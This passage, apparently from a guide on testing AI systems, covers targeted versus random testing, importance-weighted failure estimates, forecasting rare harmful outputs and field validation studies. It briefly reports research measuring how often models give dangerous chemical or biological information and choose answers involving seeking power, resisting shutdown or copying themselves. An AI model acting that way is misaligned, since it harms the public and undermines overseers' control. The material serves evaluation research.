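These checks can't reveal cases that nobody thought to write. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model to apply CheckList to it. The team had already tested the model extensively and customers were using it, but the team still found many new bugs with CheckList.

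## Searching for failures and estimating how often they would occur

An automated search can find failures that nobody thought to write a test for. It uses each result to choose the next test, so that most tests target likely failures. Choosing inputs because they are likely to cause failures, instead of at random, is called *adversarial sampling*. The inputs can still be ordinary requests from honest customers.

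To search for failures in the shop's agent, the owner might start with an account-recovery request that failed, vary its details, keep the variants that also fail, and vary those again. After 1,000 runs, the owner may have hundreds of failures to repair. As with hand-written edge cases, the percentage of runs that failed is not the live failure rate. The list of failures also doesn't show how much repairing them would improve the agent's reliability.

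### Random tests against targeted tests

Software engineers debated the value of targeted tests long before language models existed. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with *partition testing*, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. They found that the two methods were almost equally likely to expose a failure, although partition testing had seemed certain to do better because it uses knowledge about the program.

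Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated and extended the comparison. Suppose there are *K* classes, a share *pᵢ* of random inputs falls in class *i*, and the program fails on a fraction *θᵢ* of that class. With *K* tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

partition testing, one test per class: 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_K)

random testing: 1 − (1 − p₁θ₁ − p₂θ₂ − … − p_Kθ_K)ᴷ

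In Duran and Ntafos's model, each class of inputs had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly every input. In the other classes, it failed on less than 5% of inputs. Hamlet and Taylor varied these figures and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be the better choice if its tests took much less effort to produce.

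Partition testing has a limited advantage over random testing, even in a case designed to favour it. Suppose there are *K* equally common classes, and the program fails on every input in one class and on no others. Partition testing with one input from each class is certain to find the failure. Random testing with *K* inputs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ᴷ, which is about 63% when there are many classes.

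The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone classes rarer among random inputs. They concluded that partition testing helps only when it tests more heavily where failures occur, and that dividing the inputs evenly among a program's features does not do this. They proposed extra tests for the parts of a program there is reason to distrust, such as code changed late in the project or written by the least experienced programmer.

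They also distinguished finding failures from gaining confidence that few remain. If a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, a tester can be highly confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chose the classes.

### Many repairs, little improvement

In these comparisons, a test set succeeded if it exposed at least one failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked instead how reliable the program would be after its developers had fixed every failure the tests exposed. They grouped the inputs on which a program fails into *failure regions*, where a single repair fixes every input in a region.

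Let *qᵢ* be the chance that a live input falls in region *i*, and *dᵢ* the chance that a targeted test does. After *T* tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate in use is

random testing: q₁(1 − q₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − q₂)ᵀ + … + q_m(1 − q_m)ᵀ

targeted testing: q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + … + q_m(1 − d_m)ᵀ

Each term is the region's contribution to live failures, multiplied by the chance that all *T* tests missed it.

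Suppose one region causes the shop's agent to fail on 1 live request in 100, and 20 other regions each affect 1 request in 10,000. The targeted tester has a good sense of the rare problems and hits each of those regions with 4% of tests, but hits the common region with only 0.1%. The results after 100 tests would be:

| | Random tests | Targeted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rare regions repaired, on average | 0.2 of 20 | 19.7 of 20 |
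| Chance of repairing the common region | 63% | 10% |
| Live failure rate before testing | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Expected live failure rate after repairs | 0.56% | 0.91% |

The targeted tester makes about 20 repairs and the random tester makes fewer than one on average, yet random testing leaves the agent more reliable. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". If the targeted tester also suspected the common region and 5% of the tests hit it, the expected failure rate would fall to about 0.01%, far below the rate after random testing. Targeted testing is therefore better when the tester suspects the failures that customers meet most often.

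A tester who is good at guessing where small problems lie may still miss a reliability target. In another of their examples, one region causes failures on 1% of live inputs and five others on 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The developers want to reduce the total to 1% or less and can run six tests. A tester who hits each small region half the time, and the large one 1% of the time, finds at least one failure in 97% of cases, compared with 9% for random testing. But this tester meets the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for random testing. The average failure rate afterward is still slightly lower than with random testing, 1.24% against 1.44%, so the choice depends partly on whether the developers care about the average or about meeting the target.

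Whether targeted or random testing works better also depends on the number of tests. One program had a fairly common failure region that targeted tests found easily and 19 rarer ones that they hardly ever hit. Targeted testing was ahead after 400 tests, but random testing caught up at about 1,300. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure rate was 0.07% with random testing and 0.19% with targeted testing.

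All these calculations assume that every repair works and breaks nothing else. That is optimistic for conventional software and more so for an agent based on a language model, because changing its instructions or training it further can alter its answers to unrelated requests. Finding a failure does not lower the live failure rate unless someone repairs it. The agent needs a new calibration after repairs, as it does after any other change.

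Random testing has almost no chance of exposing a failure that affects one request in a million, so targeted testing is the only realistic way to find and remove it. But Frankl and colleagues point out that targeted testing can't demonstrate that the program now fails that rarely, because the remaining failures may be ones the tester didn't suspect.

### The corrected estimate

A tester can convert the results of a search into a live failure rate by importance weighting, as for a changed mix of tasks, except that here the tester creates the difference between the two distributions on purpose. The tester has to know the probability of each request *x* in live traffic, here called *p*(*x*), and its probability in the search, *q*(*x*). Each failure gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so for *n* searched requests the estimate is

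F̂ = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the agent failed on request *i* and 0 if it succeeded.

Suppose the agent fails in 200 of 1,000 searched runs, and each failed request was 200 times as likely to come up in the search as in live traffic. Each failure then has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. The estimated rate of this failure on live requests is 200 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%, compared with 20% in the searched runs.

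A random sample of 1,000 live requests would miss this failure 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.37. The search also gives a more precise estimate, with a 95% interval of about 0.09% to 0.11%. A random sample would need about 250,000 requests to match that precision.

Weighting can't account for failures on requests that the search could never generate. A small chance of generating them is enough in theory but may not be in practice. Suppose the agent fails on another 0.05% of live requests, which the search generates only once in 10,000 runs. Their weight is 0.0005/0.0001, or 5. A search of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including none of them, which leaves the estimate near 0.1% when the true rate is 0.15%. If the search includes one, that failure adds 5/1,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.6%. The estimate is right on average over many searches, but any one search will probably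 give too low a figure, and the error won't be visible in its results.

### Early results from simulations

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach at DeepMind on two simulated tasks. One agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, while the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints.

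The finished agents failed too rarely to give enough examples to train the predictor. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. The researchers therefore trained the predictor mainly on records from earlier in each agent's training, when it failed more often. This works only if the earlier versions fail in ways similar to the finished agent.

| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
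|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The researchers required estimates of the failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. They obtained the true values from separate sets of random runs, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

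Guided tests found failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random ones, but they estimated failure rates only 14 and 34 times faster. The quickest way to find a failure is to keep trying the starting condition most likely to produce one, whereas estimating the overall rate requires covering all the conditions that contribute to it.

Uesato and colleagues showed that the estimate is most precise when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) times the square root of *f*(*x*), the agent's chance of failing on *x*. If two requests are equally common and the agent fails on them 64% and 4% of the time, the search should try the harder one four times as often, even though the agent fails on it 16 times as often. In practice nobody knows *f*(*x*), so the search uses the predictor's output instead. A poor predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every relevant condition has some chance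 of being selected, but it can make the estimate much less precise and, when the number of runs is limited, often too low.

Another method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still fail on others. A shop that retests its agent only on past complaints could be falsely reassured in the same way.

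Guided tests also helped in choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had no failures in random testing, so it gave no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the cars around a self-driving vehicle to make hostile manoeuvres at selected moments and otherwise follow patterns from recorded human driving. Because most moments on the road carry no risk of a crash, they trained the neural network controlling these cars only on dangerous moments, discarding more than 99% of the recorded steps.

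The basic experiment simulated 400 metres of two-lane highway. The self-driving vehicle crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests with hostile traffic, compared with about 1.6 of every 10 million with ordinary traffic, a difference of roughly 20,000 times. When each crash in hostile traffic was weighted by how likely the same manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Reaching the chosen precision took an average of 91,000 tests with hostile traffic, compared with 190 million with ordinary traffic.

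Hostile testing reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of about 2,100, even though it made crashes 20,000 times more frequent. The 190 million ordinary tests would produce about 30 crashes, while the 91,000 hostile tests would produce nearly 300. Hostile testing needs more crashes to reach the same precision because the crashes have unequal weights, so a few can dominate the total.

Feng and colleagues also tried having the hostile cars collect training data using the behaviour they were currently learning. Crashes became steadily more frequent during training, but the crash rate estimated from the resulting environment was too low, even after weighting. A rising number of failures is therefore not evidence that a search will give a good estimate.

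### Requests have no known probabilities

Both simulations had a known or well-estimated *p*(*x*). A program generated the starting conditions in Uesato and colleagues' simulation, and Feng and colleagues used recordings of human driving to estimate how often drivers make each manoeuvre. There is no comparable source for estimating *p*(*x*) for customers' messages. Most exact wordings occur only once, so a log of requests can't show how common each one is. A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that is the chance that the model would write it, not the chance that a customer would send it.

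The probability *q*(*x*) that the search produces a given request *x* can also be hard to calculate. If a program keeps rewriting a request until the agent fails, many sequences of changes could lead to the same final wording, and *q*(*x*) is the sum of their probabilities.

It is more practical to estimate how often a particular condition occurs in live requests. Suppose the shop's owner searches for failures and finds that the agent often fails when a customer pastes in an earlier email thread. The owner then tests a range of typical threads, and the agent fails on 80% of them. If three of 3,000 logged requests contain a thread, the estimated live failure rate from this condition is 0.1% × 0.80, or 0.08%.

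Three logged cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. The 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the failure rate from this condition could be from about 0.02% to 0.23%. Another 10,000 searched runs would barely change that range. Counting threads in a larger log would narrow it without anyone having to check the agent's answers.

Threads found in the search for failures can't be used to calculate the 80% figure, because they would probably be harder than the ones customers usually paste in.

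Deliberate misuse is even harder to weight, because past logs don't give a reliable *p*(*x*) for inputs built to defeat a safeguard. An ordinary customer may almost never send such an input, but its probability depends on how many people are trying to defeat the safeguard and what they know. If one of them publishes a method that works, it can become common within days.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

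A developer can also try to predict rare failures without searching for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, used a few hundred requests to forecast what a model would do over tens of thousands. A language model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a harmful request once might comply on one attempt in 10,000. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can measure it even when no failure has yet occurred, because the model's internal probabilities give the chance that it will produce a particular text.

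Small probabilities add up over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities, since the requests with those probabilities often account for most of the risk. The developer measures the probability *P* for each request in the sample and converts it to a score:

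s = −log(−log P)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let *s*(*n*) be the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n* it follows a straight line against log *n*:

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many common distributions, the largest values approximately follow this pattern.

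An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow:

| Request | −log P | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 1 in 100, measured | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| Highest 1 in 1,000, measured | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Highest 1 in 10,000, forecast | 4 | 1.8% |
| Highest 1 in 100,000, forecast | 2 | 13.5% |

Here −log *P* halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold. None of the 1,000 measured requests would be likely to cause a failure in a single attempt, but one request in 100,000 is forecast to cause a failure at least 13.5% of the time.

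#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

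The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, so the average error was less than two percentage points.

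A comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the highest ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true figure 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and counted those containing a telltale word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

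Another experiment had no hostile users. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was much smaller when no instructions in the sample made the bad answer the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18. The model may also behave differently in a longer task than its answers on a short test suggest.

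#### What the forecast assumes

The shop's owner could in principle use this method to estimate how often the agent would disclose another customer's address. The owner would need a random sample of live requests and many replies to each. If a request had an elicitation probability of 1 in 3,000, 100 replies to it would usually contain no disclosures, so the owner would need far more replies or access to the model's internal probabilities. A program would also have to recognise disclosures, because 100,000 replies would be too many to read by hand.

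The straight line may not continue beyond the sample. Suppose the agent discloses an address whenever two customers share an account, which happens in 1 request in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of including no such request. If every other request has a very low elicitation probability, the ten highest scores will then all come from those other requests and won't reveal the problem. Over 100,000 live requests, however, the agent has an 86% chance of disclosing an address at least once.

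Chance also affects the forecast because it depends on only ten scores. The published method gives no uncertainty interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. In a separate test of how to divide a search budget between two models, they found that the forecasts tended to overestimate the risk slightly, and that the overestimate grew as they extended the line further.

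The researchers tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample. They expect the method to extend to millions or billions of requests, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They also drew the sample and the later requests from the same distribution. New uses of a product, or attackers who adapt to its defences, would change that distribution, and the forecast does not account for that.

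Searching for the worst input avoids the assumption about the tail, but the researchers also point out that it can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of input. For the shop, a search that varied the number of customers on an account might reveal the shared-account problem that the forecast missed. The owner would then need only the log to find out how many accounts have more than one customer and how often those customers write in.

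## Tests in the domain of use with experts and real users

In a generated or searched test, a tester or a program supplies the tasks, and a program often marks the answers too. *Domain testing* moves the test into the setting where the system will work. It can take tasks from that setting, have people who do that work judge the answers, and have the intended users operate the system. For the shop's agent, the owner would use this month's requests, have experienced support staff mark the replies, and let customers type their own messages.

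Any of these changes can lower a success rate, and each needs a different fix. If live requests are harder, the owner needs checked answers on harder requests. If staff reject replies that an automatic check accepts, the owner needs a stricter check. If customers leave out details that the test requests always included, the agent may have to ask more questions. If a test changed all three at once, the owner would know that the old figure was wrong but not what to fix.

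### One sepsis model in several hospitals

In medical research, *external validation* means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to develop it. A well-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a conventional statistical model from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

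The researchers measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts on 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the alerts were right, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

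The Michigan test differed from Epic's own in how it was graded, as well as in the hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and removed scores for patients whose alert came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The gap of 13 to 20 points therefore reflects differences in both hospital and grading, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

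Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give a better idea of how much the site affects the results. They ran both the original model and version 2, which Epic released in 2022, on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout.

| Model | Epic's AUC | AUC in independent tests |
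|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second row comes closest to testing the effect of place alone. The four systems used the same sepsis definition and the same formula, since version 1 has fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes. Yet the AUC varied by 19 points, a spread that includes Epic's original range. Earlier external validations of version 1 varied even more, from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but they did not share a protocol.

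Version 2 did about as well as Epic had reported, or better, probably in part because Epic trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to grade it. Each health system had also adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, so the results don't show how version 2 performs without that adjustment.

Even so, the sites differed in ways that matter for anyone setting a threshold:

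| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who have sepsis | Cases that begin in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The intervals for the AUCs extend only about a point either way, so chance does not explain the differences. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

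Wong and colleagues think that the mix of cases explains part of the variation. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long hospital stay, and the two systems with the highest AUCs saw more of the first kind. This is the effect of task shares described earlier, with types of sepsis instead of types of request. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. With Oregon's rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

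The detection rates also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because version 2 gives no usable score in that time unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

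Version 2 was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, kept the tasks and answers the same and changed only the judge. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the title, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a change, and a program runs tests to decide whether it works.

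METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before.

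The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. To avoid counting this general strictness against the agents, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this correction, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the tests (95% interval about 19 to 30 points). Before the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the tests passed a little under 60% of the agents' changes, while maintainers would have accepted a little under a quarter, or about a third after the correction.

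The interval around the corrected gap is too narrow, because METR treated the 68% acceptance rate for human work as exact. With 47 changes, the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone could put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is large at either end. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, and the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

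Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In others, the maintainer found that the change did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. A firm that wants working code for its own use might ignore the first kind of rejection but not the second. The tests seem to rarely fail a change that maintainers would accept. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and accepted a change on only one of them.

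METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study doesn't settle whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only the models that led the benchmark when they were released.

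### Researchers judging work on their own questions

Open-ended research has no set of tests to run, so an expert has to judge it from the start. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the result as they would a conference submission. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

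The reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People helped only by fixing the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. A test that checked only whether the experiments ran would have passed both papers, but the reviewers objected to the choice of data and to the conclusions. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

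Each agent also had AI reviewers for its drafts. The built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance and listed many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it gave serious and trivial faults similar weight. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied on it too heavily. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the built-in reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

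The human judges were not neutral either, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Blind review by a conference avoids this but is inconsistent. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

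Two failures in two attempts show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 78%, by the method used earlier for samples without failures. The low scores and detailed reviews are stronger evidence than the count. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had many of the same faults, although it found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human researchers.

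### People with the model and the model alone

In a benchmark, a program submits each question in a fixed form, usually with everything needed to answer it, but a person using a model has to decide what to ask and which parts of the answer to believe. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, measured how these decisions affect the result in a randomized trial with 50 US physicians, who each worked through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times.

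| Who answered | Answers graded | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 119 | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 125 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 18 | 92% |

Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial is consistent with a small loss or a moderate gain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. All three groups had the same cases and marking scheme, and the graders did not know who had written each answer. Apart from chance, the 16-point difference between the median scores of GPT-4 alone and physicians with GPT-4 therefore comes from how the model was used.

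That difference reflects more than physicians ignoring good advice. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs without training. The marking scheme also gave credit for listing the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and physicians, who had an hour for six cases, may have left out findings they had considered. On the final diagnosis alone, the group with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

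GPT-4 scored 92% on cases in which clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, so the score does not estimate how well it would diagnose patients by itself. Goh and colleagues had physicians use the model, but on written cases rather than in a clinic, and they warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

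The benefit may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. The group with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, cautions that differences in the tasks, the information supplied and the scoring could all explain why the results differed.

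Members of the public describe their own symptoms without medical training. Google Research's *SymptomAI* had 13,917 people each talk to one of five symptom-checking agents built on Gemini Flash 2.0. Two weeks later the researchers asked what diagnosis, if any, a healthcare provider had given them, and clinical experts compared the agents' suggestions with those diagnoses. Agents that interviewed people were more accurate than ones that let people lead the conversation. This test is much closer to real use than written cases are, but people who never saw a provider had no diagnosis to compare, and they may have had milder or more ambiguous complaints. Google also developed the agents it tested.

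The form of a question can change a measured failure rate. One study presented emergencies as written clinical cases and reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that the test format contributed to such failures. It compares five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in the original restricted format and as messages that a patient might write. It concludes only that testers should measure the effect of the format, as they would check any other instrument, and does not claim that natural wording makes the failures disappear. With 17 scenarios, a single changed answer moves a model's rate by about 6 percentage points.

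### Separating the three causes in one test

The owner of the shop can learn the causes of a gap from one set of problems by changing one thing at a time. Suppose 200 customers contact the agent about current problems. For each problem, a member of staff also writes a complete request containing every relevant detail, and the agent answers that separately. An automatic check and an experienced colleague then judge the results:

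| Who wrote the request | Who judged the result | Successes in 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Automatic check | 184 | 92% |
| Customer | Automatic check | 164 | 82% |
| Customer | Experienced colleague | 140 | 70% |

The problems are the same in every row, so the first drop, of 10 points, comes from the way customers describe them, and the second, of 12 points, comes from the judging. Comparing the 92% with the agent's rate on complete requests from the archive would show the effect of the problems themselves. The size of each drop could depend on which change comes first. The owner can check this by having the colleague also judge the answers to the staff's requests.

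Reusing the same conversations also makes the comparison more precise. If, out of 200 conversations, the colleague rejects 28 that the automatic check passed and accepts 4 that the check failed, the 12-point difference in success rates has an interval of about 7 to 17 points. Using two separate samples of 200 conversations with the same success rates would widen the interval to about 4 to 20 points.

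Trials with people still need many participants. Goh and colleagues recruited 50 physicians, which they calculated would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 200 physicians, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Having each physician solve more cases helps less than adding physicians, because the same person's results tend to be similar.

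Expert judges can score the same answer differently. In the diagnostic trial, the graders first practised on answers from 13 physicians and trainees outside the trial. Two of them then graded each answer independently and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was 0.66 on *kappa*, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The shop's owner should therefore have two people judge at least some of the conversations independently, and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on a quarter, the 70% depends a good deal on which colleague did the judging.

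Results also age quickly. Goh and colleagues ran their trial in December 2023 and published it ten months later, and the newest model in METR's comparison was about five months old when the comparison was published. A firm can rerun the model-only part of such a trial on a new model within days, but it has to recruit people again to learn how they use the new model. Tests built on unpublished research also expire once the paper is public, because a later model may have been trained on the answer. An old result can still be useful where the old system is still in use. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were using version 1 of its sepsis model.

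### ARIA and routine field testing

Most of these studies were single projects with their own methods. NIST started its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to develop methods that different organisations could reuse. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. *Model testing* confirms what a developer claims the system can do, *red teaming* has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and *field testing* examines good and bad effects under regular use. An application that passes model testing can still fail field testing, for example if customers misread correct replies.

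Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported on the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The assessment combined annotators' labels of the dialogues with questionnaires answered by the testers who had held them. The two can conflict, for example when a tester is happy with an answer that an expert knows to be wrong.

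Shared scenarios let evaluators compare applications, but they differ from the setting where a buyer will use one. In GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that both general and context-specific evaluation are important. ARIA's pilot looked at problems that could arise in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. Later rounds are meant to let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. ARIA does not certify applications, so a hospital or shop cannot treat an application's participation as a pass.

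NIST has since given more of the design work to the organisations that run the tests. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework sets out four stages for designing an evaluation around a system's risks and objectives, according to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style test. An organisation that follows the manual still has to find its own tasks, experts and users, which accounted for most of the cost of the studies above.

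## Replaying and monitoring real traffic

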